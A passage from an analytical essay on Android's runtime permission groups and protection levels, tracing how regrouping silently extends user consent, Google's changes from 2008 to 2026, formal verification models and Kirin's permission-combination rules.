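Moltmann's fix, however, withdraws only the permission that moved. This stops apps from using that permission to gain others in its new group without a prompt, but it doesn't affect permissions that were already in the group. Suppose the permission to read the call log moved into the contacts group. Apps that held it would lose it. But an app that held only READ_CONTACTS would keep that permission and could then gain access to the call log without a prompt, even though its user had agreed to a contacts group that did not include the call log.

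Programming errors can also weaken consent. Because the system uses groups to decide whether to ask the user, an error in handling them can give an app access to private data. In March 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0020* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, described an error in the code that reads definitions of permission groups. An attacker could use it to get permissions without the consent dialog or any action by the user. The entry rates the flaw at 8.4 out of 10 and lists Android 14, 15 and 16 as affected.

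### Why Android 10 hid the groups

Through Android 9, developers could look up which permissions belonged to which group, either in lists Google published or by having an app query the system. From Android 10, Google told developers that apps "cannot look up how permissions are grouped".

Moltmann, who removed the information from the system's definitions, gave two reasons. First, Google had never intended the grouping to be authoritative but had not documented this, so developers assumed it would stay the same and wrote code that depended on it. Second, handling permissions and groups correctly involves many special cases that are not obvious from outside. Moltmann hoped that developers who could not see the groups would realize they should leave this work to the system.

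Google also had a technical reason. According to the Android Open Source Project, the program that shows permission prompts was part of the package installer in Android 9. Google then moved it into a separate module, PermissionController, which it can update without replacing the rest of Android. The module holds the mapping from permissions to groups, so an update can change the mapping and leave any copy elsewhere on the phone out of date.

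Even Android's own settings app could no longer rely on the definitions in the system, which it had used to build summaries such as "Apps using location, microphone, and camera". Chuang's *Use PermissionControllerManager to get permission groups* changed the app to get this information from the module instead.

Moltmann first hid the groups by leaving Android's permissions without one, but many apps crashed when a permission had no group. Moltmann's follow-up, *Give platform permissions a dummy group*, assigned all of these permissions to a group called UNDEFINED. An app that looked up the group of READ_CONTACTS would keep running, but it would get only the name UNDEFINED, which contains no information about the permission.

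Developers who wanted the real groups looked for ways around this. In the forum question *querypermissionsbygroup return null on android q*, tainy asked why a lookup had stopped working on Android 10, and another developer suggested collecting the groups by hand and writing them into the app. That is worse than the practice Google had wanted to end, because a handwritten list, unlike a system query, does not reflect changes to the groups until somebody updates it.

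Google partly reversed course in Android 12 by letting developers see the groups again. Zhang's *Expose platform permission group mapping as public API* gave all apps access to two functions that only parts of the system could use before. One returns a permission's group, and the other returns the permissions in a group. Both query the PermissionController module, so their results are current. Google still does not promise that the groups will stay the same. Zhang's *Link to getPlatformPermissionsForGroup() in PermissionInfo.group doc* added a note to the documentation that the grouping "is subject to change".

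### Whether groups should change without notice

Google has good reasons to keep the groups flexible, since it has sometimes needed several attempts to get them right. Between two test versions of Android 10 in the spring of 2019, it removed separate groups for audio files and for images and video, and reinstated the storage group they were meant to replace (Android Developers, *Class android.Manifest.permission_group*, 2019). Three years later, Android 13 added new groups for reading the same kinds of files (Android Developers, *Class android.Manifest.permission_group*, 2022). If Google had promised never to change a published group, the early attempts would have been much harder to undo.

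According to the guide that AICP hosts, some kinds of device, or devices in some regions, may use another permission model, and an app sometimes cannot get every permission in a group. Because the mapping of permissions to groups is in an updatable module, Google can correct a bad group without waiting for each manufacturer to release a new system version.

A well-written app does not need to know the permission groups. It requests each permission when a feature requires it and handles either a grant or a denial, so it works under any grouping and would have needed no changes for Android 8. Chrome needed changes because its developers had assumed that being granted one permission in a group guaranteed access to the others.

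These arguments are convincing as long as a group only determines which requests share a dialog, because little harm follows if Google moves a permission and an app shows one prompt more or fewer. But the grouping also determines which requests need no prompt at all. When Google adds a permission to a group, it extends the consent of everyone who has already allowed that group for some app, and the rule does not require anyone to tell them.

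Moltmann's revocation check does not solve this for Android's own permissions. The check compares the groups named in the system's definitions, and since Android 10 those definitions have put all of Android's runtime permissions in the same dummy group. If Google moves a permission to a different group within the PermissionController module, the check does not detect the change. Google can write separate code for each move, but users then depend on its engineers remembering to write it.

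Flexible groups also make outside scrutiny harder. Android Developers' *permission_group* still lists the groups with a short description of each, such as permissions "related to contacts and profiles on this device". These descriptions are enough to understand a prompt, but an auditor who wants to know what a user's consent covered on a particular day needs the phone's mapping of permissions to groups on that day. The guide for system developers also forbids alternative screens for managing permissions, so outside developers cannot offer users a more detailed one. The ban exists partly because programs outside the permission controller lacked the grouping data. The guide acknowledges that restricting innovation is undesirable, but gives priority to a consistent system.

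Google could keep most of its flexibility to rearrange dialogs without extending a user's earlier consent to new permissions. When a user allows a group, the system could store the list of permissions in the group at that moment, and later grant only those without a prompt. Any permission added to the group afterwards would need a new prompt, so the answer Courier's user gave about contacts would not cover her call log. Phones would have to store slightly more data, and users would see an extra prompt after some changes.

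## How permissions moved between levels and groups, 2008 to 2026

Google has changed how it classifies permissions many times since 2008. *Small Changes, Big Changes* (Zhauniarovich and Gadyatskaya, 2016) compared 16 versions of Android, from 1.6 to 6, and found that the permission system had changed in almost every one. Each move suggests that Google was dissatisfied with the earlier classification, since new rules take work and can break apps. The release history can't show whether the moves reduced harm. That would require figures on harm from before and after each move, and even those would be hard to interpret because the apps and the store's rules were changing at the same time.

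Moving a permission to another level changes how an app can get it. Splitting a group leaves the level alone but makes each of the user's answers cover less. Google has also added conditions, such as "only while using the app", which limit what a permission allows without changing its level or group. These are the main moves:

| Release | What moved | Old class | New class | Effect for the user |
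|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android 5.1 or 6 (2015) | INTERNET | Dangerous | Normal | No longer has to approve network access |
| Android 6 (2015) | Dangerous permissions in general | Accepted together at installation | Granted while the app runs | Can refuse a group and keep the app |
| Android 6 (2015) | SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW | Dangerous | App-op | Has to turn on a switch in the settings |
| Android 9 (2018) | Call log | Phone group | Its own group | Gets a separate prompt |
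| Android 10 (2019) | Location in the background | Part of the location permissions | Separate permission in the location group | Can allow location only while using the app |
| Android 10 (2019) | Physical activity | No runtime permission | Dangerous, in its own group | Gets a new prompt |
| Android 12 (2021) | Bluetooth connections to nearby devices | Normal | Dangerous, in the nearby devices group | Gets a new prompt |
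| Android 13 (2022) | Reading shared media files | Storage group | One group for images and video, another for audio | Can share music without sharing photos |
| Android 16 (2025) | Body sensors | One permission | Separate health permissions | Can share one kind of reading without the others |
| Android 17 (2026) | The local network | Included in INTERNET | Dangerous, in the nearby devices group | Gets a prompt, unless the app already holds a permission in the group |

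### The original levels and Google Play's groups

Android began with four levels: normal, dangerous, signature and signatureOrSystem, which was like signature but also covered apps built into the system. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) reports that the list users saw when they installed an app showed only dangerous permissions. Once a user accepted the list, the app kept those permissions until it was uninstalled.

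Some permissions got the normal level because they were hard for users to understand, not necessarily because they were harmless. IzzySoft, a website that catalogues Android permissions, has an old description of the System Tools group. It says users can't be expected to understand many of the group's permissions, which should generally be marked normal "so they don't get displayed".

The opposite mistake was to mark too many permissions as dangerous. *Google Android* (2009), an early review of the system's security, warned that if everything was marked dangerous, users might ignore the level "due to lack of contrast". Android came fairly close to this by the end of 2011, when it had 60 dangerous permissions and only 24 normal ones.

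Permission groups were still only categories at this time. Wei and colleagues list 11 of them, including one for permissions that could cost the user money. That group was defined by a kind of harm, whereas today's groups are named after data, devices or functions.

Wei and colleagues also looked for permissions that Google had divided into finer ones between April 2009 and December 2011. They found one possible case. Google removed a permission to read the phone owner's data and later added separate permissions for the owner's profile and social stream, but they saw no sign that Google had designed the new permissions as replacements. Most additions gave access to new functions, such as the short-range radio used for contactless payments.

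In 2014, Google Play began summarizing an app's permissions by group before installation, while Android's protection levels stayed the same. Once a user had accepted a group, an update could add other permissions from it without asking again. Zhauniarovich and Gadyatskaya cite a report titled "Play store permissions change opens door to rogue apps". In 2015, Android 6 began asking users for consent by group in the operating system itself.

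### INTERNET and floating windows

Sources disagree on when INTERNET became a normal permission. It was still classified as dangerous in the versions that Wei and colleagues studied. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) dates the change to Android 5.1, while Zhauniarovich and Gadyatskaya include it among the changes in Android 6. A copy of the guide to the Android 6 preview, *runtime permissions*, already lists internet access as normal, so Google had made the change by the time it introduced runtime prompts, and Android 6 never prompted users for INTERNET.

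A practical argument for moving INTERNET to normal is that nearly every app uses the network, so a prompt would interrupt people often and do little to help them tell apps apart. But some people would rather decide for themselves which apps can send data from their phones. Hack Liberty (2022) hosts a patch to Android's manifest, the file that defines the system's own permissions. The patch changes INTERNET from normal back to dangerous and adds a permission group for the network.

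Google's engineers moved SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, which lets an app draw over other apps, and the permission to change system settings to "an explicit toggle to enable in Settings", according to the title of a code change that Zhauniarovich and Gadyatskaya cite. Users could no longer grant SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW just by accepting a list of permissions at installation. But an early release of Android 6 granted it to all apps, according to Solanki and colleagues.

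Other permissions became easier to get when they moved to special access. The permission to collect app usage statistics had been reserved for the system, but Google opened it to ordinary apps, such as screen-time apps, if the user turns on a switch. Google thus used special access as a middle ground between permissions that were too easy to get, such as the one for floating windows, and permissions that ordinary apps could not get at all.

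### How many permissions each level contains

The table below shows how many permissions Android's own manifests define. The figures for Android 4.0.3 come from Wei and colleagues, and those for Android 6 and 9 come from *Aper* (2022), a study of how apps cope with changing permission rules. The figures for Android 11 and 13 are sums from a table in *Measuring and Characterizing (Mis)compliance of the Android Permission System* (Barzolevskaia, Branca and Stakhanova, 2024). The signature column includes signatureOrSystem, and the last column gives dangerous permissions as a share of normal and dangerous ones together.

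| Release | Normal | Dangerous | Signature | Other or unknown | Total | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android 4.0.3 (2011) | 24 | 60 | 81 | 0 | 165 | 71% |
| Android 6 (2015) | 55 | 25 | 235 | 0 | 315 | 31% |
| Android 9 (2018) | 60 | 28 | 369 | 0 | 457 | 32% |
| Android 11 (2020) | 63 | 31 | 492 | 4 | 590 | 33% |
| Android 13 (2022) | 74 | 41 | 623 | 27 | 765 | 36% |

The studies may have counted permissions slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain the fall from 60 dangerous permissions to 25. *Aper* reports 63 normal and 31 dangerous permissions for both Android 10 and Android 11, as do Barzolevskaia and colleagues, and their signature counts differ by only five.

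Part of that fall came from moves to the normal level. Zhauniarovich and Gadyatskaya name INTERNET, NFC (the short-range radio) and BLUETOOTH among the sensitive permissions that Google moved there. Marking a permission dangerous had become more disruptive by 2015, although using Bluetooth had not become safer. Before Android 6, a dangerous permission added a line to a list, and afterwards it could add a prompt. The most likely explanation is that Google reserved the dangerous level for permissions it thought were worth an interruption, which fits the advice in Android's source guide to avoid runtime permissions where possible.

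The share of dangerous permissions has risen only slightly since then. The signature level has grown much faster, from 81 permissions in 2011 to 623 in 2022, and ordinary apps can't normally get these permissions. Most of the 22 permissions at the newer internal level, which the table counts under "other or unknown", are also for parts of the system. Android's classification has therefore become much finer for manufacturers and Google's components than for users. Outsiders can't easily follow this growth, because Barzolevskaia and colleagues found only 206 of Android 13's 765 permissions in the official developer documentation.

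### Functions that changed permission

Google can change what a permission protects without changing its level or group, so counting permissions misses some changes. The Android function getDeviceId returns a number that identifies the phone. Up to Android 9, an app could call it with READ_PHONE_STATE, a dangerous permission. Since Android 10, it has required READ_PRIVILEGED_PHONE_STATE, a signature permission that Google had introduced for manufacturers by Android 4.0. Both permissions kept their levels, but ordinary apps lost access to the number. If an ordinary app that targets Android 10 or later calls the function, the system raises an error, which can crash the app.

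*Aper* gives figures for changes of this kind from Android 6 to Android 11. They add up to 140 cases in which a function required a different permission in the next release:

- In 43 cases, the new permission had a stricter level.
- In 17 cases, it had a less strict level.
- In 80 cases, the level stayed the same.

When Google changed a permission's protection level, it tightened access about two and a half times as often as it loosened access. This suggests that its earlier choices were more often too lax than too strict. The result depends on ranking signature as stricter than dangerous, which is reasonable for access by an ordinary app. Barzolevskaia and colleagues instead place signature below dangerous in their order of severity. If levels are ranked by harm, some of the 43 cases might not count as moves upward.

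### Splitting groups and permissions

Android had nine permission groups until Android 8, according to Solanki and colleagues. Google's *Manifest.permission_group* now lists 15. The additions are call log (Android 9), physical activity (Android 10), nearby devices (Android 12), and notifications, images and video, and audio (Android 13). The regrouping reflects Google's judgement rather than each phone maker's, because manufacturers can add their own permissions to Android's groups but can't move Google's permissions between them, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*.

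Google has repeatedly moved access to the call log. At first, the permission to read contacts included it. The call log later got its own permissions, which Android 6 put in the phone group. An app that a user had allowed to make calls could then get access to the call log without another prompt. Android 9 ended this by moving the call log permissions to a separate group.

Android 10 then made the call log and SMS permissions hard restricted, so they also require an allowlist entry. Google Play also limited access by asking developers for a six-page explanation of why they needed to read text messages. Solanki and colleagues report that the number of apps with access to text messages and call logs fell by 98 percent within a year. The store's rule probably contributed more to this fall than the new group, because the store can keep an app from asking for access at all, while a separate prompt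 leaves the decision to the user.

Storage was also too broad a class. Up to Android 4.3, any app could read the files on a phone's memory card. Android 4.4 began to enforce a permission for reading them, and from Android 11 apps could no longer use the whole shared storage area by default. Android 13 then separated audio from images and video, so a music player could read audio files without getting access to the user's photos. Google had tried this division and withdrawn it while developing Android 10.

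Before Android 13, an app that managed Wi-Fi connections had to declare the permission for precise location, even though it needed less sensitive access. Google's *Request permission to access nearby Wi-Fi devices* explains that such apps should now request NEARBY_WIFI_DEVICES, which belongs to the nearby devices group. Both permissions have the dangerous protection level, but the new prompt describes the app's purpose better.

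With Android 16, Google split BODY_SENSORS, which had covered readings such as heart rate, skin temperature and blood oxygen, into narrower permissions. In a newsletter to developers of health apps, Google (2025) told those targeting Android 16 to request a separate permission for each kind of reading, such as READ_HEART_RATE or READ_SKIN_TEMPERATURE. These permissions belong to a health group that Google had built for Health Connect, its system for sharing health records between apps. Google divides access to symptoms in the same way, so an app can request access to records of coughing, but no single permission covers all symptoms.

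Finer permissions give developers more to maintain. According to Google, an app that reads heart rate on both older and newer watches has to declare BODY_SENSORS, limited to API level 35 and below, as well as READ_HEART_RATE. Google also keeps revising the finer permissions. Android 13 added a separate permission for reading body sensors in the background, and Google replaced it three years later.

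### Conditions and one-time grants

Before Android 10, an app that a user allowed to read the phone's location kept that access until the user withdrew it. Android 10 replaced the yes-or-no question with three options: always, only while using the app, or never. The Android Open Source Project notes that this change applied to all apps, including those targeting older releases.

The condition depends on a separate permission for background location. Android's code lists permissions that have been split in this way, and each entry gives the old permission, one or more new ones and a target version. If an app targets an older version, Android treats a request for the old permission as a request for the new ones too. The e Foundation's copy of the code has one entry that splits off background location at API level 29 and another for body sensors. Google's *Request background access to body sensor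 data* says the body sensor split is modelled on the location one.

Android 11 let users restrict the camera and microphone in the same way. It also added one-time grants, which Solanki and colleagues date to Android 10, and began to withdraw sensitive permissions from apps that users had not opened for a few months. None of these changes altered a protection level. Location was still a dangerous permission, but users could now grant much less access to it than in Android 6.

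Conditions can also apply to apps that already hold a high-level permission, or to particular data. Since Android 10, an app has needed the user's consent as well as a signature permission to capture the screen. In Android 17, Google delays access to one-time passwords in text messages for most apps that target that release, even if the user has granted the SMS permission. The SMS group covers login codes along with all other messages, and this rule restricts access to the codes without creating another group.

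Android 17 also lets apps avoid some permissions. Android Authority reports that an app that uses the contact picker doesn't receive later changes to the selected contacts. Gadget Hacks' *Android 17 Beta 3 Location Privacy* describes a system-drawn button that gives an app the precise location for the current session without a dialog. Help Net Security's *What’s new in Android 17* quotes Matthew McCullough, who manages products for Android developers at Google, as calling this "temporary, session-based access only to the data the user explicitly selects".

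With a picker, the user chooses which contacts to share and the app never gets the entire address book, so Google doesn't have to decide how risky it is to share all of it. This works for data that people can choose item by item, but it's less useful for a backup app that needs everything.

### What happens to earlier approvals

A new classification often takes years to affect apps that are already installed. Permissions that users had accepted under Android 5 stayed granted after an update to Android 6, although users could now revoke them. When phones were upgraded from Android 9 to Android 10, the system put all existing hard-restricted permissions on the allowlist. In the e Foundation's copy of Android 16, upgrade code carries an app's BODY_SENSORS status over to the new health permissions, and Song's *Health* identifies READ_HEART_RATE as the successor to BODY_SENSORS.

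Without these transitions, an update could disable a heart-rate monitor or a user's messaging app overnight. They also mean that access narrows later than the release date, so a phone can run the newest Android while many of its apps still have access that users approved under an older classification.

### The local network in Android 17

The local-network permission in Android 17, released in June 2026, partly reverses the earlier decision to make INTERNET a normal permission, which is granted automatically. Until then, any app with INTERNET could also contact other devices on a home or office network, such as televisions and smart lights. Google's *Local network permission* says an app could use this access to build a fingerprint of the user or infer the user's location.

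Android 16 let developers test a restriction on local network access, using NEARBY_WIFI_DEVICES as a temporary permission. Apps that target Android 17 need a new dangerous permission, ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK, for this access, while ordinary internet access remains normal. Bluetooth access changed in a similar way. It was dangerous in 2011 and normal by Android 6, and Android 12 placed part of it under new dangerous permissions. In both cases, Google seems to have found that the normal class included something it wanted users to decide about. The earlier move to normal had still spared users many prompts, so the reversal doesn't prove that it was a mistake.

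Google put ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK in the nearby devices group. The Android Developers Blog (2026) confirms that users who have granted an app another permission in the group "will not be prompted again". If someone allowed an app to connect to Bluetooth headphones in 2023, an update may therefore let it search their home network without asking again. The grouping makes some sense because both permissions let an app find nearby devices. But a list of everything connected to a home network reveals more about a household than a pair of headphones does, and the user agreed before the group included network access.

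This isn't easy to notice in the public documentation. Google's list of groups still describes the nearby devices group as the one for discovering and connecting to Bluetooth devices. In the e Foundation's copy of the manifest, the new permission has the placeholder group UNDEFINED, like Android's other runtime permissions.

Android 17 carries over a user's earlier approval of the nearby devices group to the local-network permission, but resets the count of refusals for that permission so that the app can ask again. Without the reset, an app that had been refused the group might no longer be able to ask for anything in it. Google reasons that the user may have refused before the app could explain why it needed the local network. The same reasoning would apply to users who approved the group, since nobody had explained the local network to them either.

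Apps that target an older release and hold INTERNET get the new permission automatically. They keep their access until their developers raise the target version.

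## What can be worked out about coarse and fine schemes

Some effects of a different scheme on the same apps can be calculated, although the release history shows only how Google redrew its levels and groups. Given an app's requests and the user's answers, the grant rule determines how many prompts appear and how much access the app gets.

### Three rules applied to one app

Suppose a phone app declares six dangerous permissions. Three are in the contacts group: READ_CONTACTS, WRITE_CONTACTS and GET_ACCOUNTS, which lets the app list the accounts on the phone. The other three are in the call log group: READ_CALL_LOG, WRITE_CALL_LOG and PROCESS_OUTGOING_CALLS. The app first requests READ_CONTACTS and READ_CALL_LOG. Later it requests the other two contacts permissions, but never the other two call log permissions. The user agrees to every prompt.

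| Rule | Prompts | Permissions held | Held without their own prompt | Held or obtainable without another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every permission | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Android 8 rule | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Older rule | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Under the Android 8 rule, the app does not hold WRITE_CALL_LOG or PROCESS_OUTGOING_CALLS, but it would get both as soon as it requested them. After the second prompt, both grouped rules let the app obtain all six permissions without prompting the user again, so the Android 8 rule reduces only the number the app holds before it requests the rest.

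Holding fewer permissions helps if an attacker can only trick an app into misusing its existing access, but not if the attacker can run code inside the app.

The same count works for any app whose user always agrees. Let k be the number of groups from which the app requests something, r the number of permissions it requests, and d the number it declares in those groups. Asking for each permission separately would take r prompts. The Android 8 rule takes only k, so the user sees r − k fewer prompts, but the app also gets r − k permissions without a separate decision from the user. The older rule also takes k prompts, but it gives the app all d permissions.

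Developers can also increase d by declaring more permissions in an update. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, tested this on phones running Android 16. They installed an app that requested one permission from a group, granted that permission, and then installed an update that requested another from the same group. In all nine groups they tested, Android granted the new permission without a dialog or a notification.

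Users can't reverse these grants one at a time. Akanji and colleagues describe an app that has access to photos and gains access to videos in an update. The settings page has a single switch for both, so a user who wants to revoke access to videos must also revoke access to photos. For the phone app, two group switches allow 2² = 4 combinations, while six separate switches would allow 2⁶ = 64. Few people would want to consider 64 combinations, but someone who wants the app to read her contacts and not change them needs a combination that the two switches don't offer.

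### What formal models prove

The phone app illustrates only one sequence of requests. To reason about all possible sequences, researchers have built formal models of the permission system. Such a model defines the states a phone can be in and the actions that move it from one state to another. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can happen, and a postcondition, which describes the result.

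In *A certified reference validation mechanism for the permission model of Android* (2017), Betarte, Campo and colleagues modelled Android 6 in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In their model, an app can use a grouped dangerous permission if its manifest declares the permission and the user has granted the group. They proved that nobody can grant such a permission individually, and that an app can have the right to change contacts without anyone having granted that permission individually. They argue that this violates the principle of least privilege, under which an app should have only the access it needs.

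These two results follow almost directly from the model's assumptions. For grouped permissions, the model records only which groups an app has, so it cannot represent an individual grant. The proofs confirm that the older rule has this effect for every app, but they are not independent evidence that phones followed the rule.

*Towards a certified reference monitor of the Android 10 permission system* (De Luca and Luna, 2020) updated the model to include the Android 8 rule. A reference monitor is the part of a system that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. For each app, the updated model separately records the permissions the app holds and the groups its user has authorized. These records reflect the distinction between what the phone app holds and what it can obtain. After two prompts, the phone app would have two permissions and two authorized groups.

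In the model, the system can grant a permission automatically if five conditions hold:

- The app's manifest declares the permission.
- Android or an installed app defines it.
- Its level is dangerous.
- The app does not already hold it.
- The user has authorized its group for this app.

The phone app's four remaining permissions all meet these conditions after the second prompt. The action then adds only the permission in question, as Android 8 requires.

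De Luca and Luna proved several properties related to consent. The system can grant a permission automatically only if the user has authorized its group. When the user withdraws a group, the app loses every permission in it. An app can regain a withdrawn permission only through a new grant, which may be automatic. They also describe a proof that an app can get a dangerous permission only from the user or through an automatic grant, but the formula they print covers only permissions without a group.

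The model also allows a less reassuring state, in which the system can grant a permission automatically even though the app holds no other permission in the group. This could happen if the user authorized the group and later revoked all its permissions, but the system kept a record of the authorization. A user who had revoked an app's access to her contacts would probably expect a prompt before the app got it back. De Luca and Luna do not call this a security flaw, since Google might have wanted to avoid asking the user again, and they found the documentation unclear.

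The proof shows that the model's rules allow such a state, not that a phone ever enters it. In Android's code, Android Open Source Project's *Fix Dynamic Permission group auto grant behaivor* counts a group as granted in only two cases: all the permissions were granted automatically, or the app holds one of the group's platform permissions, which Android itself defines. This test depends on individual permissions and how the app got them, whereas the model relies on a separate record of authorized groups. A proof about the model may therefore not hold for a phone with this code.

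The same caution applies to De Luca and Luna's proof about groups that mix protection levels. Google's documentation says a permission of any level can belong to a group, but De Luca and Luna could not find out what happens when a normal and a dangerous permission share one. They modelled the worst case the documentation allows, in which automatically granting the normal permission at installation also authorizes the group. In this model, an app could get the dangerous permission without a prompt. They had not observed this on a phone, so the result is evidence of a gap in the documentation rather than a known fault in Android.

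Finer prompts would not solve every problem with consent in the model. An app that can read certain data can sometimes pass this access to another app. De Luca and Luna proved that if the user then withdraws the first app's permission, the second app may still be able to read the data. The user's decision about the first app was as fine as it could be, but it did not revoke the access that the app had passed on.

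### Checking the proofs by machine

Coq checks proofs, but people have to write most of them, and the proofs for the Android model took about 18,000 lines. Cristiá, De Luca and Luna (2022), in *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Android Permissions System*, translated the model into {log}, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. To prove a property, they had {log} search for a case that violates it. If {log} establishes that none exists, the property holds. {log} proved 24 of the 27 properties, using 801 searches that took about 22 minutes on a laptop.

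{log} can also construct an example to show that something is possible. To show that an app can be granted a permission automatically while holding none in that group, it produced a state with just one app and one dangerous permission. The app declares the permission and the user has authorized its group, but the app holds no permission in the group. A tester could try to reproduce this on a phone. Since {log} used a translation of the same model, its agreement with Coq makes errors in the proofs less likely, but does not rule out a mistake in how the model represents Android.

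A much smaller model illustrates how much depends on what researchers put into it. In *Towards a Formal Approach for Detection of Vulnerabilities in the Android Permissions System*, Sayyadabdi, Tork Ladani and Zamani (2022) tested the rule that "No request for a normal permission may lead to obtaining a dangerous permission." They had in mind a known flaw in Android 6, in which a malicious app defines a normal permission with the same name as a victim app's dangerous one. If the user installs the malicious app first, it gains access to the victim's data.

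Their checking program was bound to find a violation, and did, because the granting step in their model gives an app a dangerous permission whenever it has asked for a normal one. The exercise shows how to state and check such a rule, but adds little evidence about Android. Sayyadabdi and colleagues also noted that nobody had formally studied one-time permissions or the context-dependent permissions introduced in Android 10. The proofs therefore leave out the conditions Google has used to narrow grants without changing their level.

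### When too many permissions carry a warning

The models take each permission's level as given, but someone has to choose it. *Google Android*, the 2009 review that warned about a loss of contrast, says that when an app defines its own permission, this choice is left to the developer's "will, intuition or common sense". If a developer marks a harmful operation as normal, apps get access to it too easily, but according to the review, marking everything as dangerous is just as risky.

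Suppose a system has 100 permissions, ten of which could allow serious harm. If the designer marks 20 as dangerous, including those ten, half of the marked permissions deserve the warning. If the designer marks all 100, only one in ten does. The designer has included every harmful permission in both cases, but in the second, users learn nothing from the warning because every permission has it.

A finer scheme causes this loss of contrast when each new class also gets the strongest warning. A designer could divide contacts into ten permissions and keep the contrast by marking only two of them as dangerous.

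The review predicted, without measuring user behaviour, that typical users would click through the warnings in the list they accepted at installation. It suggested that their desire for the app would influence them most. Since Android 6, dangerous permissions have triggered a prompt, while normal permissions are granted without one. A prompt is a stronger signal than a label on a list, though it too would weaken if prompts became routine. This argument supports keeping the dangerous level small, but it gives no way to calculate how small.

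### Permissions that are harmful together

A list of levels can also miss harm that comes from a combination of permissions, even if each permission has the right level. Courier, for example, has access to both the address book and the internet. The 2009 review warned that apps could use this kind of pairing to spy on their users.

Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel (2009), in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification*, proposed judging combinations directly. Their tool, Kirin, reads an app's manifest at installation and compares it with nine rules. Most of the rules forbid a set of permissions, not a single one. For example, an app must not have all three of these:

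- ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION, which gives it the phone's precise location
- INTERNET, which lets it send data to a server
- RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED, which lets it start when the phone starts

A map app needs location and network access, and an alarm clock may need permission to start when the phone boots. An app with all three permissions can begin tracking the phone's owner whenever the phone is switched on, even if she doesn't open the app. On a current phone, only the location permission would produce a prompt, because the other two have the normal protection level. De Luca and Luna describe the network access that INTERNET gives as irrevocable, so users can't control one part of many harmful combinations.

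Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel tested the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in Google's store. Kirin flagged ten, or about 3 percent. The researchers considered the functions of five of these dangerous enough to call for extreme caution. The other five had plausible reasons for their permissions, judging by their descriptions, so these were arguably false alarms. Because the sample consisted of popular apps rather than known malware, the test does not show what share of malicious apps the rules would catch.

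Could a designer get the same result by giving each permission a number of risk points and rejecting apps above a limit? For Kirin's rules, this is impossible. One rule forbids RECEIVE_SMS together with WRITE_SMS, since an app with both could tamper with incoming messages. Another forbids INSTALL_SHORTCUT together with UNINSTALL_SHORTCUT, since an app with both could replace the browser's icon with one that opens an imitation. Call the points for these four permissions a, b, c and d, in that order, and the limit t. To reject both pairs, the designer needs

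a + b > t and c + d > t, so a + b + c + d > 2t.

But Kirin accepts an app with only RECEIVE_SMS and INSTALL_SHORTCUT, and an app with only WRITE_SMS and UNINSTALL_SHORTCUT. That requires

a + c ≤ t and b + d ≤ t, so a + b + c + d ≤ 2t.

They can't both be true, whatever points the designer chooses. Levels don't solve this either, because if an app is rated as risky as its riskiest permission, two permissions that are acceptable separately are always acceptable together.

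Checking every combination by hand is not practical either, because the roughly 100 built-in permissions counted in the 2009 review form about 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Kirin's nine rules cover only the attacks its designers thought of. They also apply to one app at a time, so two cooperating apps could split a forbidden set of permissions between them.

Designers can sometimes create a single permission to cover a harmful combination of permissions. Android 10's separate permission for background location covers much of what Kirin's tracking rule was meant to stop, but apps that need the combination can still use it.

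Kirin is also a reason to keep permissions fine even if prompts are coarse. Its rules distinguish an app that only receives messages from one that can also alter them, which they could not do if the manifest listed only a general right to use SMS. A program, unlike a user, can easily compare hundreds of permissions, so the system can record and check access in more detail than it shows to users.

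### How much attention finer prompts need

This analysis does not determine whether users would be safer with more prompts. Counting shows that an app can gain permissions without asking the user, but not how many real apps do so or what they do with the access. It also treats every prompt as a real decision, although users may tap "allow" without reading it.

Whether separate prompts are safer depends on how many of them the user reads carefully. Suppose that exactly one of the phone app's four requests is harmful, that each is equally likely to be the harmful one, and that the user refuses it if she reads its prompt carefully. Under the Android 8 rule, two of the four requests get a prompt. If she reads 80 percent of prompts carefully, her chance of stopping the harmful request is 2/4 × 80 percent, or 40 percent. With four separate prompts, her chance equals the share she reads carefully,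 so separate prompts are safer as long as she still reads more than 40 percent of them that way.

In general, separate prompts protect the user better if she reads more of them carefully in total, even if she reads a smaller share. Different assumptions could shift this result either way. A dishonest developer would request the innocent permission first, so that the harmful one never gets a prompt under the Android 8 rule, which favours separate prompts. But a user might refuse the whole contacts group because she suspects what else it covers, so one grouped prompt could stop several harmful requests. People also answer prompts from many apps, so extra prompts from one app could make them less careful with all the others. We can't deduce from the rules how much attention falls as prompts multiply, so that has to be measured in studies of people using phones.

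## Measurements of what apps request and receive

Anyone with a copy of an app can read its manifest, so researchers can compare millions of apps and count how often an update adds a permission from a group the user may already have allowed. The most detailed studies use apps from 2009 to 2019, and Google has since changed some of the rules they examined.

### Requests before runtime prompts

Barrera, Kayacık and colleagues collected the top 50 free apps in each of the 22 categories of Google's store in December 2009 for *A Methodology for Empirical Analysis of Permission-Based Security Models* (2010). These 1,100 apps requested 119 different permissions, including 38 that app developers had defined. INTERNET appeared in 686 apps, or 62 percent. The tenth most common permission, which lets an app start when the phone starts, appeared in only 63, and many appeared in just one or two.

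To find out which apps made similar requests, Barrera and colleagues wrote each app's requests as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per permission. They used an algorithm called a self-organizing map, which starts with a grid of 100 points with random values. It takes each app in turn, finds the point whose values are most like the app's, and shifts the values of that point and its neighbours slightly closer to the app's. After many rounds, apps with similar requests end up near each other on the grid. Apps from different store categories often ended up together, so an app's category was a poor guide to the permissions it requested.

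Barrera and colleagues proposed dividing the most heavily used permissions and merging rare ones, which would keep the total number of permissions about the same. For instance, an app that goes online only to fetch advertisements could request access to one advertising company's servers instead of the whole internet. The permissions to install and uninstall shortcuts could be merged.

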